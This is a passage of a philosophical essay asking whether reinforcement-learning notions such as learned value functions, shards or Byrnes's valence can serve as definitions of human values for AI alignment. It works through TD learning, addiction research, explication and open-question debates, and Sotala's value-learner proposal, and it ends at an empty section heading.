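# Are values learned value functions, shards or valence? Reinforcement-learning definitions of "values" and whether they change the subject

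## What do "reward", "value" and "valence" mean in reinforcement learning and brain science?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and its literature often describes the target as "human values". An engineer who wants a machine to learn those values has to decide what the machine should look for, which could be a pattern in what people choose, a belief about what matters, a feeling, or some quantity that the brain computes. Some alignment researchers propose to settle this by defining values in terms of brain mechanisms or reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

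In *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion from 2022, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, asked which of two meanings "human values" had. The phrase could mean everything a person wants, desires or prefers, or only what the person would name if asked for their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. Byrnes thought most people meant the second, but he had met alignment researchers who meant the first, and he considered their question easier because it is directly about brain algorithms.

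Another participant suggested a third reading, that human values are whatever properties of the world people tend to bring about. Byrnes replied with an example of two brothers who both smoke and want to quit. One succeeds, while the other fails every time and smokes until he dies. Byrnes asked whether they have the same values about smoking or opposite ones. The other participant conceded that "values" fits better with what people say they want. Quintin Pope, who also took part, preferred to keep the word vague for now, because a precise definition written by confused people could steer their thinking in ways they would not want. That is a fair worry, and the technical vocabulary adds to the confusion because "value" already has its own meaning there.

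### Rewards, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else and may include parts of the agent's own body. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, breaks the interaction between agent and environment into discrete steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which is essentially the information it has about its situation. It takes an action, then receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives either one action for each state or a probability for each possible action.

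The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so it helps to know how much reward to expect from here. A value function gives that quantity for each state s:

V(s) = E[r1 + γ r2 + γ² r3 + ...]

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after it, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the sum. Only the next reward counts if γ is 0. Discounting also keeps the total finite for an agent that never stops. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

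V depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same chess position has a high V for a grandmaster who will find the winning line and a low V for a beginner who will blunder. The agent does not know the true expected sum that the formula defines. It has only a learned estimate, which may be wrong.

Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of making coffee to distinguish reward from expected future reward. Drinking the coffee is worthwhile in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected future reward for someone whose policy leads from grinding to drinking. An agent can therefore act sensibly even when very few states carry any reward.

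In a machine, a programmer writes the rule that produces rewards, but an animal isn't given rewards from outside. Haas reports a puzzle that Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward: the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches an animal as a sensation, so the animal itself has to turn sensations into rewards. Evolution may have built circuits for this. Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), describes innate drives, which are circuits that mark some situations as good or bad, such as eating when hungry. Juechems and Summerfield think people may also generate reward by tracking their distance from goals they have set themselves, such as getting married. If so, some rewards depend on goals the person already has, which complicates any attempt to explain a person's goals by their rewards.

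Haas leaves the question open, and it is still unsettled. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* list the interpretation of "reward" among the field's underexamined commitments. Their programme includes a talk by Paul de Font-Reaulx, who holds that biological reward signals are evidence about a more basic quantity that minds represent and optimise for, roughly as perceptual signals are evidence about other properties. On that view a reward signal could mislead, much as an optical illusion does, whereas the textbook view rules this out because it takes the reward signal to define the goal.

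### A sound that predicts food

An agent could learn V by waiting to see how much reward eventually arrives. Haas borrows an example from Sutton to show a quicker way. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday. She could wait for Saturday's weather and then correct her method. But if on Tuesday she puts the chance at 60%, she already has reason to mark Monday's forecast down. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, works like this. Each estimate moves towards the one that follows it:

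TD error = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × TD error

The agent has moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. The TD error is the gap between the reward it predicted and what it now expects after one more step. The step size α (alpha) is the fraction of that gap the agent corrects each time.

Suppose a rat hears a sound, waits through a short silence and then gets food, which produces a reward of 1 and ends the trial. α is 0.5, γ is 1, so nothing is discounted, and every estimate starts at zero. The sound comes at unpredictable moments, so we keep the estimate for the time before it at zero.

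On the first trial, the TD error is zero until the food arrives. It is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the silence rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from sound to silence produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the food arrives, and the estimate for the sound rises to 0.25. The food now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the estimate for the silence to 0.75. On the third trial, the onset of the sound produces an error for the first time, because the rat moves from a state with an estimate of 0 to one with an estimate of 0.25.

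| Trial | TD error when the sound starts | TD error when the silence starts | TD error when the food comes | Estimate for the sound afterwards | Estimate for the silence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

With more trials, both estimates approach 1. The error at the food shrinks towards 0, while the error at the sound grows towards 1. Neuroscientists have seen the same shift in the firing of dopamine neurons. If the experimenter withholds the food on the fifth trial, the error when the food was due is 0 − 0.94 = −0.94, and the estimate for the silence drops to 0.47.

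At the end of training, then, the reward when food arrives is still 1, the value estimate just before it arrives is 1, and the TD error is 0. When used loosely, "the brain's reward signal" can refer to any of these three quantities, which behave quite differently.

### Actor, critic and world model

The rat in the example only predicts. Many systems that also choose actions have two learning components. The actor holds the policy and selects actions, while the critic holds the value function and produces the TD errors that train both components. When an action leads to a positive TD error, the actor becomes more likely to take that action in that state again, and the critic raises its estimate for the state. In the usual design, the actor learns only from these errors and never receives the reward itself. Some methods have no critic and never estimate V. They try out whole policies and keep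 the ones that collect the most reward.

The agent stores the estimates in the table and looks them up, and they change only when it passes through the same states again. Other agents have a world model, a representation of how things are that predicts what will happen, and can compute a new estimate by simulating what would follow from each choice. Suppose that after the fourth trial the rat falls ill from the same food in a different cage. Its stored estimate for the sound stays at 0.69 until it goes through more trials. An agent with a world model can combine "the sound leads to food" with "the food makes me ill" and immediately arrive at a negative estimate.

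The psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran an experiment much like this in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea. After three such sessions, the injected rats would not touch the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected from the dispenser, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although no press had ever made them sick. Most researchers take this as evidence that the rats used a world model, though some dispute it. A year later, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. The nausea sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second, whose pressing had become a habit, which suggests that an animal can keep working for food it would refuse to eat.

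### Three things called "value"

After four trials, the rat's estimate for the sound is 0.69. A reinforcement learning researcher would call this the sound's value, meaning the reward predicted under a policy. An agent can have a value estimate in this sense without caring about the sound or knowing that it has the estimate.

When people speak of someone's values, they usually mean what that person cares about and would stand by, not the estimates their brain has learned. What someone values can also differ from what is worth valuing. For example, if backing down from an insult has always brought a nineteenth-century duellist shame, his brain will have learned a low value estimate for backing down. He also values his honour, and would say so with some pride. But he might be badly mistaken about whether that sort of honour is worth dying for, and reading the estimates in his brain would not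 obviously settle the question.

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains compare options, uses "value" in a sense between its meaning for an algorithm and its meaning for a person. Haas explains that mainstream economists mostly treat value as a theoretical construct, meaning that people choose as if they were maximising something. Neuroeconomists hold that the brain really does assign a subjective value to each option, in a common currency that makes unlike things comparable. They infer these values from people's choices, then look for neural signals that match. In one such line of work, larger sums of money lost some of their appeal when they came with more demanding tasks, and the researchers could express the effort as a cost. The method measures what people choose in a laboratory, and critics of preference-based definitions of values reject the further step of treating the result as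 a measure of what people value.

### Valence, wanting and liking

"Valence" also has more than one meaning. It often means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, but Byrnes uses it for a control signal. When someone thinks "I could open the window right now", a positive signal keeps the thought in mind, and the person may get up and open the window. If the signal is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles off in a new direction.

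Valence in Byrnes's sense can differ from how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. Suppose someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater. They don't enjoy the climb, but the thought of fetching the sweater has positive valence because it includes the expected warmth. Someone else, working on an equation, considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help and drops the idea. That thought has negative valence even though it isn't painful.

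Byrnes describes valence, in reinforcement-learning terms, as a mixture of reward and value function. Innate drives can set it directly, as when pain makes it negative. It can also depend on expected outcomes, as when the idea of walking to get candy appeals to a hungry person because of the candy. Byrnes adds that "people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence" should sound almost like a tautology. A person who does a dreaded task must have had some motive, if only to get it over with, and that motive made the thought positive on balance. His empirical claim is that the brain contains a single signal with these effects.

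Experiments on rats also support the distinction between motivation and pleasure. In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he and his colleagues believed this too, and thought wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing, until their own rat studies changed their minds. Those studies measured liking by a rat's immediate, untrained reactions to a taste. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports later findings that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it. Blocking dopamine does the reverse, but neither change reliably alters the liking reactions.

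Human addiction also shows that dopamine is not the same as pleasure. Repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, making it respond more strongly. If dopamine were pleasure, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out, addicts should come to enjoy their drug more and could get by on less of it, but nobody thinks addiction works that way. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting and liking normally rise and fall together, but in addiction the wanting stays extreme long after the drug has stopped being pleasurable, even when the addict knows the harm it does.

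Berridge and his collaborator Robinson put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. Ordinary wanting has a goal that the person can state, such as finishing a degree. "Wanting" is an urge triggered by a cue, and its strength depends on what the cue has come to predict and on the current state of the dopamine system. Edmund Rolls questions how fundamental the separation is, calling it an "apparent dissociation" in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). On his theory, genes or learning specify a reward once, and that one specification accounts for both the work an animal does to get the reward and the emotion it has on getting it.

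Byrnes places his valence nearer to wanting than to liking, and he treats incentive salience, the psychologists' term for "wanting", as roughly synonymous with what valence does when a person attends to an object. The two seem to match less closely than that, because Berridge and Robinson separate cue-driven urges from considered goals, whereas positive valence covers every motive a person acts on, including considered ones. For example, a smoker who throws away their cigarettes acts on a thought with positive valence despite a strong "want" to smoke.

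The three restatements define values in terms of different parts of this system. One identifies a person's values with the brain's learned value function, its running estimate of future reward. Shard theory, which Pope later developed with Alex Turner, identifies them with shards, sets of context-triggered influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards. Byrnes builds them out of valence, so what people value depends on which of their thoughts the valence signal keeps or discards.

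## What must a definition of "values" preserve to avoid changing the subject?

Suppose a woman who has smoked since she was 17 craves a cigarette about once an hour, wishes she didn't, and has twice tried to quit. She says her family matters most to her, yet she leaves dinner halfway through her daughter's story to smoke. Each of the three definitions implies something about what she values. If one implied that she values cigarettes above her daughter, its defenders could say they had discovered an uncomfortable fact about her, and critics could answer that the definition was no longer about values.

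Who is right depends on how far a definition can depart from ordinary usage before it changes the subject. Alignment researchers have mostly not addressed this question. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Philosophers have argued about redefinition for much longer.

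### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that inquiry often advances by explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four conditions for the replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases where people used it. It should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use, fruitful, in that it helps people state general laws, and simple.

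Carnap's example was warmth. People once judged by touch which of two things was warmer. Temperature agrees with touch in most cases, and a thermometer provides the rule for using the concept. Temperature also appears in the law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, and both the rule and the law are simple. Carnap did not require a perfect match with the old concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, all four conditions are matters of degree, and he accepted that biologists could stop counting whales as fish because the narrower category was more useful to them.

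A learned value function does well on most of this list. It has a one-line formula and already appears in theories that predict how dopamine neurons fire, so the dispute is almost entirely about similarity.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication leaves philosophical questions unresolved. He thought that offering a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one was the same kind of mistake as giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes he understood the human heart.

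Pinder gives the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. Replacing warmth with temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer will show which of them has misjudged the temperature. But it doesn't explain whether Jessica or Luke was wrong about the plate being warm, or why neither seemed wrong.

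Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which serves many purposes crudely. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine built for cutting them, and nobody accuses her of avoiding the question of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher later pointed out that this is because her problem was never about pocketknives. Someone who does want to know how to use a pocketknife will learn nothing from a microtome.

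A neuroscientist who wants to know why the smoker reaches for a cigarette at ten o'clock every morning can use whatever concept best predicts the behavior. The smoker herself may ask whether smoking goes against what she cares about. Her question uses the everyday concept of values, so an answer in terms of predicted reward could fail to address it at all.

Pinder adds that Strawson's objection to scientific replacements has force only when someone discards the old concept. A researcher could say that the smoker's brain has learned high estimates for states in which she is smoking, and also that she values her family, without changing the subject. The objection gains force if the researcher then says that those estimates are the smoker's values.

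Strawson considered another kind of explication, in which the new concept stays as close as possible to the old one. He granted that this could help, but thought the help would come mainly from explaining how the two concepts are connected, which requires an accurate description of the old one. He seems right about this. Anyone who defends a restatement as a faithful account of values needs to know what ordinary valuing is like.

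### Filling enough of the role

David Lewis and Frank Jackson had a method for deciding how much similarity is enough. It starts from platitudes, the things that everyone who understands a word takes for granted. Together the platitudes describe a role, and the word refers to whatever fills it. Lewis illustrated this with a detective who tells the guests at a country house how three unknown people, X, Y and Z, carried out a murder. The guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, so these three are X, Y and Z, and they would be even if the detective had got one or two details wrong.

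*Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* describes how Jackson and Michael Smith extend the approach to ethics. They hold that people can derive certain truths about morality from the platitudes that define moral talk. Lewis, who accepted a looser fit with the platitudes, suspected that nothing perfectly deserves the name "value" but thought that something might deserve it well enough.

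That tolerance helps the restatements, since no brain mechanism is likely to match everything people say about values. It also makes the verdict depend on which platitudes count most. People pursue what they value, make plans around it, spend money on it and miss it when it is gone. The smoker does all of this with cigarettes, but she would not stand by her smoking if asked to defend it. In a simple count of platitudes, that would be one small mismatch among many good fits.

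### Moore's open question and Railton's answer

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) argues against any definition of "good" in natural terms, however close the fit. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But people can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, and Moore thought they could sensibly ask the equivalent question about any other definition. He specifically rejected the definition of good things as those we desire to desire.

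The usual reply to Moore's argument is that a statement can be true without being obvious. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it was. The argument is therefore stronger against definitions that claim to report what a word already means than against claims to have discovered what the word refers to.

Moore's argument was about what is good, but it also applies to the restatements, which concern what a person values. Someone can accept that the smoker's brain predicts a lot of reward from cigarettes and still ask, without sounding confused, whether she values them. A defender of the value-function account has to explain why that question sounds sensible, much as a chemist can explain why people once wondered what water was.

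Peter Railton accepted that such questions will always stay open. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he proposed what he called reforming definitions, which revise a word's meaning instead of reporting it. He argued that nobody can prove a definition, but that an open question can be more or less disturbing and definitions can do their job better or worse. He asked whether a reformed word could still play its part in evaluating things, and whether it helped to build empirical theories supported by evidence.

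Railton's own proposal about what is good for a person began with the notion of a subjective interest. A person has a subjective interest in something when it has "positive valence" for them and normally excites an inclination towards it. Byrnes builds on a similar notion. Railton rejected it as an account of anyone's good because people's inclinations so often come from ignorance or confusion. He gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagined a Lonnie with full information and faultless reasoning about means, and asked what he would want the actual Lonnie to want. The informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account those are what is good for him.

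The definition also helps explain why two people who both act on their wants can feel different afterwards. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did.

A person's good is not the same as their values, since someone can value a thing that is bad for them. Even so, Railton's two demands are reasonable to make of the restatements. It is easy to see how a definition in terms of reward or valence might support empirical theories. It is much less clear whether the word "values", so defined, could still be used to evaluate things.

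### Does the topic have to stay the same?

Philosophers now discuss these problems as part of conceptual engineering, which tries to improve concepts instead of only describing them. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, argue that a topic can continue in some respects but not others. After a redefinition, people may or may not still be able to understand one another, report what earlier speakers believed, and use the word to talk about what mattered to them when they used it before. They may also draw different conclusions from the same sentence. How much each of these matters depends on what the people in the conversation are trying to do.

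McPherson and Plunkett apply this to Railton's definition of "good" by imagining two possible outcomes. In the first, people understand each other, but the word no longer guides their deliberation. In the second, it guides them as before, but they keep misunderstanding each other. People deciding how to live could reasonably say that only the first outcome changes the topic, while people who mainly need the word to settle matters with each other could reasonably say that only the second does.

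Others have questioned whether sameness of topic is worth protecting. Belleri (2021) distinguishes inquiries that let a word's meaning change along the way from inquiries that don't, and argues that this distinction makes Strawson's objection much weaker. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) goes further and proposes that the main goal of conceptual engineering should be to change topics for the better. By contrast, *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration* (Mamin 2025) holds that some revisions need strict sameness of subject matter. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises, and tries to answer, the further difficulty that a philosopher might keep the subject and still leave the original problem unsolved.

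Belleri's distinction does much to settle what a definition of "values" must preserve. A scientist who wants to predict behaviour can change the word's meaning, or drop the word, and lose nothing. But the proposal that a machine should respect human values sounds right because people already think their values, in the everyday sense, deserve respect. Suppose a hospital promised to honour its patients' values and then defined "values" as whatever raised activity in their dopamine neurons. Patients who had welcomed the promise would have good grounds to complain, however exact the definition was. A definition meant to tell engineers what machines should aim at therefore has to stay much closer to ordinary valuing than one meant only for the laboratory.

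### What it is to value something

The best-known case comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. An unwilling addict wants his drug and also wants to be free of it. These two ordinary desires conflict, but he also has a desire about them. He wants the wish to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says, a force that is not his own moves him. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same cravings but doesn't care which of his desires wins.

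The first of these addicts is an earlier version of the smoker. Research on addiction gives some support to Frankfurt's picture. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that once an addiction is under way, the desire for the drug takes on a life of its own. People cannot control their dopamine systems, but they may still have some control over how those systems influence what they do, so Holton and Berridge do not conclude that addicts are helpless.

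In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson instead took valuing to involve a judgement about what is worth doing, and argued that urges can arise without one. In his examples, a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks there is anything to be said for doing it. Watson also challenged Frankfurt to explain why a desire about desires should have special authority, since it is one more desire and a person could be as indifferent to it as to any other.

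Lewis dropped the judgement and held that to value something is to desire to desire it, as Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?*. The smoker desires cigarettes but doesn't desire to desire them, so she doesn't value them. She does want to want an evening at the table without a break, even on nights when the balcony appeals to her more. This definition gives the right result using only desires, which any theory of the mind needs anyway. It also keeps a link to motivation, because people who don't want what they value at least want to want it.

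Defining values in terms of desires about desires has counterexamples. A politician might want to love football only because football fans vote, and few people would say that he values football. The smoker's wish to lose her craving could be similar, if all she cares about is living long enough to see her grandchildren. Her wish would then reflect how much she values her family, and would be little evidence of her attitude to cigarettes in themselves. The definition has to exclude wishes held for ulterior reasons, which requires a distinction between ends and means.

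Social psychologists study values by asking large numbers of people about them. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, values are broad goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's lives. Examples are security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to. The smoker's devotion to her family fits easily under benevolence. A craving that lasts five minutes is much too narrow and brief to count as a value.

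Miles (2015), in *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, tested whether Schwartz's kind of values predict what people do. Across 25 European countries, they predicted 15 kinds of behaviour in areas including family and religion, although which behaviours they predicted varied by country. People reported their own behaviour, so someone who likes to think of herself as generous may exaggerate both how much she values generosity and how generously she acts. Miles therefore added an online task in which people made a real decision on the spot. He concluded from the results that values also work through fast, automatic mental processes. So the general principles that people endorse on a questionnaire do seem to have some influence on action, even when people don't stop to reflect.

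### The five tests

This gives five features of ordinary valuing against which to judge a restatement.

| Test | What a definition should do | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Separate valuing from craving | She craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't |
| Ends | Separate what a person values for itself from what is only a means | She cares about her daughter for her own sake, and about the bus to work because of her job |
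| World | Make values about things, and not about the person's own signals | She wants her daughter to be well, which differs from feeling sure that she is |
| Error | Let a person be mistaken | She could misjudge what would help her family, or how much she cares about her career |
| Guidance | Explain why values bear on what to do | Her daughter's story is a reason to stay at the table |

A philosopher could dispute any of these requirements, and by Lewis's standard a restatement might fail one and still deserve the name. How much a failure matters also depends on what the definition is used for. Someone predicting cigarette sales can ignore whether smokers endorse their desire to smoke, but someone deciding what a machine should help a smoker do has to consider it.

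The sharpest critics of **endorsement** are philosophers of addiction. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend a "liberal" account on which addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them (summarized in *Savulescu and Foddy*, a 2020 online discussion of their paper from the University at Buffalo). The smoker might be ashamed, or telling doctors what they expect to hear, when she says she wants to quit. Sincere people can also be wrong about what they value. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't. Many readers think his refusal shows what he values better than the principle he professes. Such cases are evidence against equating endorsement with what a person reports, which is a problem for Byrnes's definition of values by self-report.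 But the smoker's craving still differs from her love for her daughter, and a definition that measures both only by their strength will miss that difference.

The **ends** test depends on how people respond to substitutes. If a quicker train line opened, the smoker would give up the bus without regret, but nobody could offer her a substitute for her daughter. John Dewey resisted a sharp division between means and ends, arguing that people judge an end partly by what reaching it requires, and that every end, once reached, becomes a means to something further. His argument is a good reason to expect many mixed cases, such as a job taken for the money that comes to matter for itself, but a weaker reason to count bus timetables among the smoker's values.

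If the smoker cares about her family, she has good reason to refuse a drug that would permanently convince her they were thriving, whatever was happening to them. To pass the **world** test, a definition must make sense of her refusal. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted. Hedonists reject the test because they think experiences are all that anyone ultimately values. The test should still allow for people who value some of their own states, such as peace of mind or the pleasure of music. It excludes only definitions on which everything people value is one of their own states.

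**Error** covers several kinds of mistake. Lonnie was wrong about what milk would do to him. A man who has always said that his work comes first may learn when his wife falls ill that he was wrong about himself. And the duellist may be wrong that honour is worth dying for. Most philosophers would accept that the first two kinds are possible, but a thorough subjectivist denies that the duellist can be mistaken about this. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) takes a middle position. It holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, so our present attitudes can be mistaken, although the standard still comes from human psychology. Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. Reward could also leave room for error if it were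 only evidence about what someone values.

As for **guidance**, Railton remarks that we would not believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed any urge to be honest, even when it was easy. The restatements can easily explain such urges, because reward and valence are parts of theories about what moves people to act. They less easily explain why the daughter's story still counts in favour of staying at the table when the craving is stronger.

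Philosophers disagree about how closely values must be linked to motivation. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith sets out three plausible claims that seem to conflict: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes one has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. One way to resolve the conflict is to give up the second claim, as Railton does for morality. He describes a knave who sees that his conduct is unjust and asks why he should care. But the knave doesn't value justice, and Railton keeps the link between valuing and motivation. That link must still be fairly loose, because a deeply depressed person may feel no pull towards her friends for months, and few of them would conclude that she had stopped valuing them.

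## Are values the brain's learned value function?

Kaj Sotala proposed the first of the three restatements at a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. His paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, was meant for designers of value learners, hypothetical AI systems that would find out what people value and then act on it. Sotala (2016) complained that nobody had given a satisfactory account of what such a system should look for. He suggested that human values are concepts, and that people's feelings about those concepts encode the brain's value function.

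### What preferences leave out

The standard alternative came from economics, where a preference is whatever leads a person, in a given state and world, to pick one option over another. A utility function can represent a person's consistent preferences by giving each option a number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) labelled alignment research that models people this way "preferentist".

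Real people's preferences are not consistent, but Sotala thought this was far from the most serious problem. Economists can predict what people will buy without knowing why. That is useful in economics, but all four of Sotala's complaints stem from the lack of an explanation for people's preferences.

Inner conflict is one case in which choices don't show everything a person wants. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his drug and also wants to be rid of that desire, but his choices show only the first. Sotala adds an experiment called Less Is More, in which a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets whichever tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so they end up with two. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they like having fewer treats. The experimenters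 didn't report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes they were not happy.

Choices also don't show whether the chooser enjoyed the result, since wanting and liking have separate mechanisms in the brain. Sotala found it intuitive that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want. His third complaint was that a list of today's preferences leaves out how they arose, so it can't be used to predict how they might develop.

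The last complaint concerns new situations. American law once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aircraft arrived, it was unclear whether a farmer could forbid them to fly over his fields. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld its decision, with Justice Douglas writing that "common sense revolts" at the alternative. Sotala guesses that the new rule harmed landowners very little and made a great deal of travel possible. To see that, one has to know why people wanted to control the space above their land, because the preference "ownership should extend upwards without limit" gives the wrong answer by itself.

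This complaint matters most for AI, because a capable system would keep creating situations that nobody had formed a preference about. People care about much more than their actions can ever show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a rational structure that would let a machine infer some of a person's values from others. His solution does not require values to be estimates of reward. Sotala's complaints are good evidence that a definition needs some inner structure, but they leave open whether that structure is a value function.

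### From evolved rewards to feelings about concepts

Sotala starts with evolution, which favours animals that leave surviving descendants. No animal can observe its own lifetime reproductive success, so it can't learn by trial and error from that. It can learn from rewards, and evolution can shape what counts as a reward. Singh and colleagues had put this into a formula:

best reward function = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

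Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r, F(h) is its fitness, and E averages over the environments it might be born into. In one of their simulations, agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of life. The best reward function still rewarded them in that period for learning simple skills they would need later. Sotala takes this to explain why children enjoy play and exploration for their own sake.

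Suppose an animal gets a reward in state s1 and can reach s1 in a single action from any of four other states. Those four states may look nothing alike, but the animal benefits from treating them as similar because each is one step from the reward. Sotala therefore expects animals to develop concepts that group situations by the reward they lead to.

His main evidence was a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that had learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representations of two screens lay close together when it predicted similar future reward from them, even if the screens looked different. Screens that looked alike but had different predicted rewards lay further apart. This is weaker support than it seems, because the program's whole task was to estimate future reward, and its representations would be expected to line up with those estimates.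 The result also leaves open whether human concepts are organised in the same way.

Then come the feelings. Most human concepts carry affect, a feeling that is positive or negative, and Sotala suggests that the affect encodes at least part of the value function. He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. (Whether a prediction of reward could ever make something valuable for its own sake is a difficulty for the ends test.)

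Affect does behave in some ways like a value function. It depends on the state of the body and on the circumstances. Salt-deprived rats come to like a taste they normally hate, and a person out alone at night finds a familiar path repellent. Affect also spreads back from an event to the things that lead to it. Someone who fears snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, later becomes anxious wherever a friend might suggest the zoo, and eventually avoids whatever leads to such occasions. In the earlier example, the rat's estimate moved back in the same way, from the silence to the sound.

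Feelings also predict behaviour. One study found that high-school students' feelings about images linked to health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it. But almost any theory on which feelings matter would predict these results, and neither study measured participants' predictions of reward.

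The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work connects this account to moral values. He told people a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned them at once and then looked for reasons, such as birth defects, that the story had already ruled out. On Sotala's account, people condemn the siblings because the concept of incest carries a strong negative feeling. He admits that his framework would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

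Sotala compares his proposal with one by Eren Sezener, who identified a person's values with their reward function and wanted a machine to infer it from their actions. Sotala objects that an agent with a single reward function always maximises one total, which seems to rule out inner conflict. A set of concepts, each with its own feeling, can contain conflicts, and it can change as the brain updates its estimates.

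Values in the everyday sense are less flexible than that. A good value function for food has to fall after lunch, and Sotala counts affect's sensitivity to context in its favour. But if the smoker finds the thought of her daughter unpleasant after a furious argument, nobody would infer that she had stopped valuing her for the evening. Rigoli's (2021) theory has a similar starting point but accounts for this steadiness better. In this theory, the brain works out which rules serve its basic values across many contexts, and those rules become ultimate values that drive behaviour whatever the context. Sotala could perhaps reply that a value is the average of the feelings attached to a concept over time, but he doesn't say so.

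### What a value learner would do with this

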